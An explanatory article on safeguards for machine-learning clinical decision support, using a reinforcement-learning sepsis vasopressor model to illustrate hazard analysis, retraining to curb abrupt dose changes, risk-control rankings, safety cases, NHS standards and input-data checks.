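# Safeguards around machine learning in clinical decisions: checks on data, display, workflow and monitoring

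## From patient data to treatment: where a model's advice can go wrong

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they make a decision. Older systems follow rules that people wrote, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer systems use machine learning. Developers fit a model to the records of many past patients, and the software applies it to the current patient. These models analyze mammograms, flag patients who may be deteriorating, suggest diagnoses and recommend drug doses.

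In most of these uses a clinician still makes the final decision, and this matters to regulators. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), to qualify the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it. Whether a busy doctor can do this at night depends on the model, but also on the data that went in, what the screen shows, how much time the doctor has, and who acts on the decision afterwards. Sepsis treatment is a clear example, because the drugs act within minutes and several people handle each dose.

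### Sepsis and its drugs

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it causes one in five deaths worldwide. In some patients, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after a large volume of intravenous fluid. Doctors call this septic shock, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) reports that over 40% of patients who have it die in hospital. These patients need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. The current international guideline, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends norepinephrine as the first choice and an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean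 arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. Staff then adjust the dose to keep the pressure within about 5 mm Hg of the target.

Norepinephrine has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, and its effect on blood pressure ends within one or two minutes of stopping the infusion, according to Pfizer's prescribing information, *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection, for intravenous use*. The same document includes an instruction to reduce the infusion gradually, since a sudden stop may cause a marked fall in pressure. Jia and colleagues list kidney failure, stroke and heart attack among the possible results of a sharp drop in dose. A sharp rise can cause very high blood pressure, a disturbed heart rhythm or fluid in the lungs. Clinicians therefore usually change the dose in small steps. In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that could harm a patient if nothing stops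 it. Jia and colleagues identified six hazards in giving vasopressors, one of which is a sudden change in dose.

### What the sepsis model learns

Experts still disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors, so researchers have looked for an answer in past records. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented as a way to learn good treatment from many past decisions, most of them less than ideal. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the model used the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston and assigned each patient to one of 750 states every four hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) describes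 a related model that feeds 48 items about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, directly into a neural network instead of assigning the patient to a state. Jia and colleagues started from this second model.

Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games and losing most of them, but no hospital could allow such experiments on patients, so the sepsis models learn from records of past treatment. For each four-hour window, the record holds the doses and the patient's condition at the start and end. Raghu and colleagues assigned a reward of +15 to each stay that ended in survival and −15 to each that ended in death. They added smaller rewards and penalties during the stay when an organ-failure score and blood lactate, which rises when tissues are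 short of oxygen, improved or worsened. The network uses thousands of such histories to estimate how much reward would eventually follow each possible dose for a patient in a given condition. It recommends the dose with the highest estimate.

The model chooses among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, with "none" as the lowest level of each. In the version by Jia and colleagues, the top vasopressor level runs from 0.45 to about 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per minute. Going from no vasopressor to the middle of that range would mean starting a 70 kg patient at about 55 micrograms a minute. Habli and colleagues explain that a model of this type might recommend such a leap because it is built on the assumption that only the patient's present state matters, so a gradual change has no advantage over an abrupt one unless the developers build that preference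 in. *medR* (2026) trains a model on the same 25 combinations with newer records, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a language model to choose among them.

Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician would have chosen. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors treat the sickest patients differently for reasons that the records only partly capture. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats this problem as central to the field. Agreement with the model may just mean that a patient was easier to treat. Raghu and colleagues also found that their model did worse in patients with the most severe organ failure, of whom they had few examples, and cautioned against relying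 on it for them. This limits its use for advising on vasopressors, since doctors in their data seldom gave the drugs to anyone else.

### One patient, from record to pump

Suppose a 70 kg patient with pneumonia and septic shock is receiving 7 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, or 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A model advising on this patient's treatment starts with the electronic record, which gathers monitor readings, laboratory results and staff entries. The record omits fluid lost through the skin and breath, and Habli and colleagues warn that a model with an incomplete picture of fluid balance could recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A doctor may disregard a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable sampling error, while the model processes it like any other number. Zhao points out that an entry may show the dose a doctor ordered, which is not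 always the dose the patient received.

Software then turns the record into the model's input, which can introduce new errors. Raghu and colleagues condensed each measurement into one value per four-hour window, often the mean. If a patient's mean arterial pressure holds at 75 for three hours and fifty minutes and then falls to 50 for the last ten minutes, the average is 74, and the input barely reflects the emergency. Unit mistakes can also distort the input. If someone enters a weight of 154 pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the software calculates the current dose as 0.045 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the model starts from a dose one band too low.

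The model uses this input to recommend a dose, which the doctor sees on a screen. A large jump is obvious if the screen shows the new dose next to the current one. Otherwise, the doctor has to look up the current dose to notice the jump, and Jia and colleagues list a doctor's failure to check the current dose as a possible cause of a sudden change.

The doctor may accept the recommendation, modify it or reject it. A decision not to follow it is called an override. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the doctor orders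 the top vasopressor band because the screen recommends it, although the monitor shows an adequate blood pressure. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when the patient's blood pressure is falling but no alert appears and nobody looks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns, based on its findings, that software a hospital buys as a second check can end up replacing the doctor's own.

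After the doctor decides, a nurse prepares and starts the infusion. Doctors set the general plan and nurses adjust the dose minute by minute, so the dose the patient receives soon differs from the one on the screen, as it usually should. A nurse can miscalculate the dose or raise it too fast, but nurses are also one of the better protections against error because they can notice that an order looks wrong and call the doctor back.

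Norepinephrine is pumped from a syringe that staff must replace, often several times a day, and the replacement alone can disturb the patient's blood pressure. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* (Cour, Bénet and colleagues, 2016) followed 764 syringe changes in 118 patients in a French intensive care unit. In 15% of the changes, mean arterial pressure rose or fell by more than a quarter within half an hour, even though automated pumps performed the switch. Half of these episodes came from the minority of changes in which the new syringe held a different concentration, probably because the tubing still contained drug at the old concentration while the pump was already running at the new speed. The researchers attributed no cardiac arrest to these episodes and could not tell whether the pressure swings affected survival. No model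 was involved, and a perfect dosing model would not have prevented the episodes.

In the last step, staff review what the model recommended, what the doctor ordered and how the patient fared. This review draws on the same record that fed the model, with the same gaps. Learning systems add another problem, because once doctors start following recommendations, their orders enter the record as ordinary clinical practice and a future version of the model may train on them. Zhao therefore asks researchers to specify how they analyse overrides and whether recommendations alter future training data.

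### When an error harms nobody and a correct answer does harm

People easily confuse a model's mistake with an injury to a patient, but there are many steps between the patient's data and the treatment, so the first doesn't always lead to the second. For example, if the model wrongly recommends jumping to the highest vasopressor dose band and the doctor rejects the advice, the patient is unharmed.

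Field data also show a gap between harmful advice and harm to patients. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports on 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model for advice. Reviewers judged that the model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes and 48 did not. The 67 are not a count of injured patients, because a recommendation can appear in the notes without injuring anyone. A later trial in 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse event that its investigators related to the tool. The two results do not conflict, because the first study measured the quality of the advice and the second measured what happened to patients.

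A model that works as its developers intended can still lead to harm. Suppose a laboratory files one patient's blood results under another patient's name. The model may correctly recommend a dose for the person whose blood was tested, but the other patient gets it. No test of the model's accuracy would reveal a fault. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that correct recommendations can also do harm when they overwhelm the capacity for referrals. Suppose a screening tool correctly refers 30 people a week to a specialist clinic that can see only 20 new patients a week. After ten weeks, 100 people are waiting, which is five weeks' worth of appointments, and the urgent cases are somewhere among them.

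Nobody knows how often either kind of event injures someone. Of 266 reports about devices with machine learning that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 16% described actual harm. This figure cannot be converted into a rate of injury, because the reports cover only events that somebody noticed and reported, do not include how many patients the devices served, and rarely separate the model's part from that of the hardware or the staff.

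### Where safeguards can stand

If several steps must fail before a patient is harmed, there are several places to prevent the harm. A control is a specific measure that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful, and a barrier is a group of related controls between a cause and a harm. For example, the alarm on an infusion pump is a control, and it forms a barrier together with the pump's other controls. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a control point at each stage between data and patient, but they present these as safeguards that still need testing, because there is little evidence so far that this kind of governance reduces harm.

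The earliest safeguards are software checks on the input, which can confirm that a result belongs to the right patient, a weight is plausible and a reading is recent. Other safeguards act on the output. They can block a dose that differs too much from the current one, or withhold a recommendation when the input or the model's confidence falls outside set limits (abstention). Both kinds have the great advantage of working without anyone's attention, but they catch only the errors that somebody anticipated.

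The remaining safeguards depend on people. The display can show the current dose and the relevant measurements beside the recommendation, so that the doctor can check it against them. The workflow can require the doctor to choose a dose before seeing the model's, as Jia and colleagues propose, and can give the nurse a clear way to question an order. Alerts can call attention to a dangerous change, but they also interrupt staff who already hear many alarms. Several of these safeguards are not independent, because they rely on the same tired doctor. If that doctor is inclined to trust the model, they may all weaken at once.

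The remaining safeguards cover the whole service over months and years. Before launch, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but the treating clinicians don't see its output. After launch, the hospital can watch for drift, meaning a change in patients, data or practice that alters the model's performance. It can also count overrides, near misses and injuries. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the model off.

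## Finding the hazards and assigning a control to each cause

Safety engineers choose controls by working backwards from the harm. They ask what could go wrong at each step of the work, trace each failure to its possible causes, and look for a measure that would stop each cause or limit its effects. Jia and colleagues did this for the vasopressor model and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, only five of which lie in the model's design. Retraining the model reduced the number of patients for whom it would recommend a sudden change by more than three quarters. Other controls are needed for the remaining patients and the other 14 causes.

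### Mapping the work

Jia and colleagues first mapped sepsis treatment as a hospital would carry it out with the model in place. The map starts with staff screening for sepsis, which they suspect if a patient has an early warning score above 3 and at least one red flag, such as a newly altered mental state. Later, the doctor settles on a dose, sees the model's recommendation and makes a final decision, and the map ends with a nurse giving the drugs. If a step is missing from the map, nobody will look for the ways it can fail. In *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same project in more detail, Jia (2021) found that descriptions of clinical pathways are often vague and full of unstated assumptions, and that quite different pathways may exist for the same condition.

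Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then examined the map with a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). SHARD adapts HAZOP, which chemical engineers use to study the flow of materials through a plant, to the flow of information. For each flow, the team asks what would happen if nothing arrived (omission), if something arrived that nobody intended (commission), or if the information arrived early, late or incorrect.

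For the last step, in which the nurse gives the drug, these guidewords led to the six hazards. "Omission" means that the patient gets no vasopressor, "commission" means that a patient gets one without needing it, and "late" means that the drug is delayed. "Incorrect" led to three hazards: the wrong drug, the wrong dose, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sudden change needs its own entry because each dose may be reasonable on its own. For example, an infusion of 50 micrograms a minute may suit a patient who reached that rate gradually but endanger one who was receiving nothing a few minutes earlier.

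The guidewords are only prompts, so the team had to judge which deviations were possible and dangerous. They dropped "early" because researchers are still studying whether patients benefit from getting vasopressors sooner. They also ruled out the model recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic, because it recommends only an amount, expressed as the equivalent dose of norepinephrine. They rated the severity of a sudden change as "major/considerable", which covers the third and fourth grades on a five-grade NHS scale from minor to catastrophic.

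### Tracing a sudden change back to its causes

A hazard at the last step can arise within that step or from a fault in what the previous step passed on. The team therefore worked backwards, examining the nurse's work first, then the doctor's final decision, the model's recommendation, the software's processing of the data, and finally the data entry.

Suppose the rate for the 70 kg patient receiving 7 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute suddenly rises to 15.4. The nurse set the pump to the ordered rate, so the error was in the order. The doctor had approved the rate on the screen without comparing it with the current one. The model had recommended 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which the patient was already getting, but the software converted this into a pump rate using a weight of 154 kg because somebody had entered the weight in pounds. The weight entry caused the error, but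 the doctor could have noticed it when approving the order, and the nurse could have noticed it when setting the pump.

A failure can also change type as it moves through the workflow. If the software crashes and shows no recommendation, that is an omission, but the doctor may then decide late, and the patient gets the drug late. Jia and colleagues therefore followed each deviation through the whole workflow instead of listing each component's faults separately. The table groups the 19 causes they found for a sudden change by where each cause arises.

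| Origin | Possible causes | Where the control belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug (1–6) | Kinked line; pump failure; line disconnected from the patient; syringe containing only saline; wrong dose prepared; poor adjustment of the dose by the nurse | Pump, nursing practice and training |
| The doctor's decision (7–9) | Failure to check the current dose; an abrupt change in the doctor's own initial choice; acceptance of an abrupt change recommended by the model | Doctor, training and information about the recommendation |
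| Model design (10–14) | Insufficient input about the patient; crude reward; unsuitable cost function; poorly tuned settings; unsuitable training data | Model |
| Input data (15–19) | Corrupted data; another patient's data entered; wrong values or units entered; another patient's test results received; incorrect test results received | User interface |

Cause 9 combines a fault in the model with a human error. Jia and colleagues excluded cause 8 from their analysis because it concerns the doctor's judgement.

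They assign the five input causes to the user interface because a well-designed screen can make such errors less likely. That is reasonable for a weight in the wrong unit, but optimistic for a test result that was already wrong when it left the laboratory, a possibility Jia's thesis concedes. The thesis recommends good systems engineering, software engineering and interface design for these causes but gives no details, so about a quarter of all the causes have no specific control.

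The list may also be incomplete. The thesis lists a display that fails to update as a cause of a wrong dose but not of a sudden change in dose, although it could easily cause one. If the nurse has lowered the infusion rate over the past hour and the screen still shows an old, higher recommendation, a doctor who follows it will order a sudden increase. In *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) attribute such gaps to the difference between how people imagine work is done and how they actually do it. They propose comparing the causes that experts predict with patterns in hospital records, so that causes can be added to the list after a system enters use.

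### Retraining the model

Jia and colleagues wrote a requirement for each of the five causes in the model's design. The input must contain enough information to control sudden changes in the recommended dose. The reward must recognise good clinical outcomes, and the cost function, which training reduces, must penalise hazardous behaviour. The developers must tune the settings on separate data and select patients by a recognised definition of sepsis. These five come under an overall requirement that sudden changes in dose should be close to clinicians' practice.

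The first version of the model, which closely followed the published design by Raghu and colleagues, met the five detailed requirements on paper. The researchers then tested it on the records of 2,160 patients held out of the training data. For each patient, they found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive four-hour windows and counted it as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. With the model's five dose levels, only a jump between no drug and the top level is that large.

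The original model recommended such a jump in dose at least once for 35% of the patients, while clinicians had made one for 3%. Only measuring the hazard itself revealed this, because the detailed requirements used words like "appropriate", which don't rule out abrupt changes in dose.

The researchers then made two changes. They added the change from the previous dose to the model's input, so that the model could take it into account, and they added a penalty to the cost function:

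penalty = λ × max(|recommended dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess above that. The developers choose the weight λ, which sets how much the penalty counts against the other goals of training. After retraining, the share of patients with an abrupt recommendation fell to 8%. The last column of the table below, taken from the thesis, gives the estimated reward for each way of dosing. A higher figure means better expected outcomes.

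| Who chose the dose | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of 2,160 patients | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8% | 8.07 |

Jia and colleagues consider the overall requirement met. This is debatable, because 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' share and the team had never defined "close" numerically. The improvement is still large, and it came from two modest changes to the training.

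But retraining also reduced the model's estimated advantage over clinicians from 3.74 points to 0.91, so about three quarters of the apparent benefit disappeared along with most of the jumps. It is hard to say how much of that benefit was real, because Jia could not test the doses on patients and instead estimated the rewards with a simulation fitted to past records. Clinicians rarely make such large jumps, so the records contain few examples of what happens after one, and the simulation is least reliable where the original model departs furthest from normal practice.

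### Doses that are dangerous for a particular condition

A limit on sudden changes does not prevent a steady dose that is wrong for the patient. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) looked for such doses in the AI Clinician's recommendations. Clinical experts helped them define four hazards, covering too little and too much of both fluids and vasopressors. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. The researchers then counted how often clinicians had made each hazardous decision in 984,269 data points from intensive care records.

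| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 data points |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Top vasopressor dose (over 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute) | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
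| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Top fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 37.4% of 9,409 |

The original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous doses than clinicians had given in three of the four situations. The difference was not statistically significant in the fourth, giving no fluid despite low pressures. To improve the model further, Festor and colleagues changed its reward, which had depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. They also subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the training data matched one of the four hazards. They chose this penalty by trial and error, as it was enough to change the model's behaviour. In total, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929.

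The retrained model made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians, but only about 6% fewer than its predecessor, and it still made nearly 19,000. The clinicians' hazardous decisions may not all have been mistakes. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well. Some patients were probably at the end of life, although the researchers had tried to exclude them, and others may have needed unusually high pressure, for example after a brain haemorrhage. The researchers did not examine whether patients did worse after the decisions they labelled unsafe.

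Festor and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is barely visible. The estimated value of the model's decisions fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians, and some fall was inevitable because the new reward includes penalties. Jia's estimates point to a much larger loss of performance. The two scores don't contradict each other, because they use different scales and models. But the AI Clinician gave up relatively few of its hazardous recommendations, and a small change in behaviour can be expected to reduce performance only slightly.

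Each study also covers a hazard that the other misses. If a patient's mean arterial pressure is 60 and the model recommends going from no vasopressor to the top level, Jia's test would flag the change, but none of the four hazards defined by Festor and colleagues covers it. Conversely, a patient could stay on the top level for a whole day with a pressure of 100, and Jia's test would miss this because the dose never changes suddenly.

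Both research teams reduced hazardous recommendations without eliminating them, because a penalty discourages abrupt changes but doesn't rule them out. The model still recommends an abrupt change when the estimated benefit outweighs the penalty. The developers could raise the penalty, but the model might then learn to avoid abrupt changes even when a patient is collapsing and needs one. Clinicians made a few such changes themselves, some of which may have been right. Somebody at the bedside has to judge whether an abrupt change is appropriate, often using information that the model never receives.

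Retraining also cannot fix problems that arise before or after the model runs, such as a lactate result that belongs to another patient or a kinked line. A hospital needs controls outside the model for causes unrelated to the model's design and for the abrupt recommendations that remain after retraining.

### Which control to try first

There are usually several ways to control a cause, some more dependable than others. The current edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks them (ISO, 2019). BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains the ranking.

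Manufacturers should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. For example, they can build electrical equipment so that nobody can touch the live parts. If that is impossible, they should add protective measures, such as a cover, a radiation screen or an alarm that calls for immediate action. They should rely on information for users, which includes warnings, instructions and training, only if the risk is still too high. Information comes last because staff must read, understand and remember a warning each time, while a physical cover works even for a nurse who is new or on a night shift.

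For vasopressors, an inherently safe design might let the model recommend only small steps up or down from the current dose. A protective measure might block any order that changes the dose by more than a set amount until a second doctor confirms it. An information control would be a message that the recommended change is unusually large. Retraining with a penalty changes the design, but it does not belong in the top class, inherently safe design, because abrupt recommendations remain possible.

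NHS Scotland's *Risk Controls* uses the ranking to grade controls in its hazard records. Safe design is strong, protective measures are medium, and information and training are weak because they rely on users and their competence. *Risk minimization*, by the medical device regulation consultancy Johner Institute, classes a pop-up warning about two interacting drugs as information. By the same reasoning, an explanation next to a recommended dose would usually be a weak control, even though it may take a lot of work to design.

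Clinical decision support can't avoid weak controls altogether, because its purpose is to inform a person who then decides. The ranking is still useful because it stops developers from adding a warning message when they could have removed the cause. A scanner that reads the patient's wristband is a better defence against data from the wrong patient than a note reminding staff to check the name.

BSI explains that after choosing a control, manufacturers must verify that they have implemented it and that it works, and then reassess the remaining risk. If the risk is still unacceptable and further controls are not practicable, they can weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, they have to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. They must also check that the control has not created a new risk. For instance, the block on large dose changes could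 delay treatment for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing if the second doctor is busy.

### Seeing the barriers together

With 19 causes and several controls for many of them, it is easy to lose track of which control addresses which cause. Engineers often show this with a bow-tie diagram. The undesirable event is the knot in the middle, with the threats that could lead to it on the left and the possible harms on the right. Lines run from each threat through the knot to the harms, and barriers sit across the lines. Barriers on the left make the event less likely, and barriers on the right limit the damage, as when a nurse notices a rise in blood pressure and turns the infusion down. A line without a barrier is a gap, which is easy to see even for clinicians and managers who wouldn't read a long table of causes.

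Jia and colleagues drew two linked diagrams. In the first, the central event is an abrupt recommendation by the model, and the threats are the five causes in the model's design. An unsuitable cost function, for example, has three controls, two in the model's design (including the new penalty for large changes) and one in its evaluation. In the second diagram, the central event is a sudden change in the dose the patient receives, and the abrupt recommendation is one of several threats on the left, along with a kinked line.

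Together, the diagrams contain six barriers: model design, data preparation, evaluation of the model, interpretability, clinicians and their training, and the infusion pump. Few of them can stop an abrupt recommendation once it appears on the screen, so that task falls to the doctor and the nurse. Design, data preparation and evaluation are finished before the model reaches the hospital. The pump's alarm protects against problems such as a kinked line and would not react to a dose that the doctor ordered. Interpretability, which Jia and colleagues support with a chart of the inputs that matter most to the model, helps only if the doctor uses it.

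### What several barriers achieve together

The benefit of several barriers depends on how they affect one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes 20 hazardous recommendations in a year. An automatic limit on dose changes stops 50% of them, so 10 reach the doctor. The doctor stops 80% of these, leaving 2, and the nurse stops 50% of what remains. One hazardous dose reaches a patient:

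20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

This calculation assumes that the barriers are independent, meaning that each one stops the same share of hazardous recommendations regardless of which ones the others let through. This assumption is unlikely to hold in a hospital.

One problem is that a doctor who trusts the automatic limit before them and the careful nurse after them naturally tends to check less thoroughly. Suppose this halves the doctor's catch rate, from 80% to 40%. Of the 10 hazardous recommendations that pass the limit, 6 now get past the doctor, and 3 of those also get past the nurse. The number of hazardous doses has tripled, from 1 to 3, although the limit and the nurse work as well as before.

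In this example, the result is worse than having no automatic limit at all. Without a limit to rely on, a doctor who stops 80% of the 20 recommendations lets 4 through, and the nurse stops 2 of those, leaving 2 hazardous doses. Adding the limit raises that number to 3, even though the limit itself works. The limit is worth having only if the doctor's catch rate stays above 60% once it is in place. Nobody can learn this by testing the limit alone, because it would pass by catching the expected 50%.

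Barriers can also fail on the same errors even when everyone stays as careful as before. The 2 recommendations that an attentive doctor misses are likely to be ones that look plausible, and they will probably look plausible to the nurse too if the nurse sees the same screen and the same misleading weight. If the nurse misses both, 2 hazardous doses reach patients instead of 1. A barrier that uses different information, such as a fresh measurement of the patient's weight, is therefore more useful than another person looking at the same figures.

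### Making the case that a system is safe

After choosing controls, developers need to show that the controls are enough. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a folder of test results, a safety case connects each result to a claim, so a critic can see which claims lack support. British regulators have long required safety cases in defence, nuclear power and the railways.

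Jia and colleagues wrote their safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which arranges claims in a tree. The top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. They chose "controlled" because nobody could eliminate the risk in such sick patients. The tree divides this claim into smaller ones, with evidence at the ends of the branches. For a sudden change in vasopressor dose, they argue that the barriers are "diverse and effective". The comparison of dose changes before and after retraining supports one branch, and the selection of suitable patient data supports another.

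The researchers deliberately leave other branches of the argument unfinished. They mark the claim about fluids as still to be developed and leave the other five vasopressor hazards for later. The finished argument therefore covers one hazard of one treatment, which is a fair demonstration of the method but not enough to start using the model on patients. The researchers say a pilot study and a clinical trial would have to follow.

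The claim that barriers are "diverse and effective" is also hard to support. The evidence that Jia and colleagues describe in detail concerns the model's training data, design, test results and most influential inputs. To show that the doctor is an effective barrier, researchers must give doctors wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. To show diversity, they would need to check in the same study whether the doctors' errors coincide with those of the other barriers.

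### The rules in England

In England, two standards cover safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use them (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). According to Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, they involve a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log, a safety case, and a documented decision about how much remaining risk the organisation will accept on behalf of its patients.

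The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* points out two differences from the international standard. ISO 14971 covers risks to everyone, including staff, while the DCB standards cover only risks to patients. The DCB standards also separate the duties of the manufacturer from those of the organisation that uses the product. If a manufacturer relies on the hospital to carry out a control, it must tell the hospital, which must then assess and implement it. This matters for decision support because many controls exist only locally. For example, a manufacturer can state in its safety case that a nurse will question any unusual dose, but only the hospital knows how many nurses are on duty at night.

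The standards date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018, before language models entered clinical work. The supporting document for NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* explains that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, meaning they must take them into account. The review itself is less precise and describes compliance as required by the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Since July 2025 the law has allowed a stricter duty to comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed this duty to also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

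Manufacturers, care providers and safety officers took part in 11 focus groups for the review in the first half of 2025. All the groups identified gaps in the standards, including the governance of artificial intelligence. They wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and found no existing standard that could replace them. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses together with its proposed approach to revising the standards.

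Compliance with the present versions is poor. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports on a survey of NHS trusts and regional care boards, in which 70% of the 14,848 digital technologies in use had no documented safety assurance and only 17% had full assurance. Most of these products may be harmless, but without the documents a hospital may have no record of which controls the manufacturer expected it to provide. Flashman, chief digital officer of the organisation Patient Safety Learning, believes that the standards are the right instrument but have become a documentation exercise to satisfy procurement. Flashman's remedies include connecting reports of digital safety incidents to the national system for learning from them, and giving clinical safety officers the time and authority to do their job.

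## Checking the input and withholding unreliable output

If someone enters a weight of 154 for a 70 kg patient, software can prevent harm by rejecting the entry before the model runs. If the entry gets through, other software can still withhold the dose the model calculates from it. Both checks work without anyone's attention, but they can miss dangerous inputs and doses that look normal.

### Five checks on the data

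Before the model runs, software can check which patient the input data belong to, what units they are in, whether the values are possible, how old they are and whether any are missing. Each check tends to miss a particular kind of error.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient identity | A result whose identifier does not match the open record | Blood taken from the wrong patient but labelled with the right name |
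| Units | An entry with no unit or an unexpected one | Pounds typed into a field marked "kg" |
| Plausible range | A mean arterial pressure of 700 | A wrong value that would be normal for somebody else |
| Age of the result | A lactate measured ten hours ago | An old value that somebody has copied forward with a new time |
| Missing values | An empty field | A field that other software has already filled with an estimate |

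The weight of 154 passes all five checks. The field is marked "kg", and hospitals do treat patients who weigh 154 kg, so a range check has to accept the number. Comparing it with the same patient's earlier weight works better. If last week's record shows 70, the new entry is 2.2 times as high. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the software could suggest that the weight was entered in pounds. Laboratories use a similar comparison, the delta check, to find mixed-up samples. Such comparisons are impossible for a patient with no earlier record, and they raise false alarms when a patient's condition changes fast, as it often does in septic shock.

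*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) describes preparing over 42,000 rows of records from patients with type 2 diabetes in Bradford, England, to train a model. The researchers could screen for impossible values, such as a negative body mass index, but could not compensate for values that were plausible but wrong. A hospital has the same difficulty with the data it feeds to a finished model.

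Software can easily detect missing values, but handling them is harder. In the Bradford records, items were typically missing more than half their values. Developers can stop the software from running when a value is missing, or they can fill the gap with an estimate (imputation). The simplest estimate is the average over all patients. If a patient's true lactate level is 6 but nobody has measured it, and the database average is 2, the model receives a value that suggests the patient's tissues are getting enough oxygen. Methods that use values from similar patients reduce this bias, but the result is still an estimate that can be mistaken for a measurement.

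A missing value may also be informative, because doctors tend to order a test when they are worried. Ryan Conmy and colleagues point out that a value may be missing for a clinical reason or just because one clinic records less than another, and that it is hard to tell which. It seems sensible for a vasopressor model not to run without a recent blood pressure and the current dose, and to show the doctor which of the other values are estimates.

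Data can also pass every check and still lead the model to a wrong output. When a patient's blood pressure collapses in the last ten minutes of a four-hour window, each reading is genuine, recent and plausible, but the average fed to the model barely changes. Developers can only fix this by changing the input, for example by adding the latest reading.

### What incident reports show about data

Reports to the FDA seem to be strong evidence for checking inputs. Researchers analysed 266 safety events involving 25 devices with machine learning, which manufacturers, hospitals and users reported between 2015 and October 2021. They attributed 82% of the events to problems with the data entering the device, and only 11% to the device's own processing.

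However, the events in this 82% were mostly caused by broken scanners. In 203 of these 218 events, the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 events. The data arrived with errors in only 15 events, about 6% of the total, and an input check could have helped only with these.

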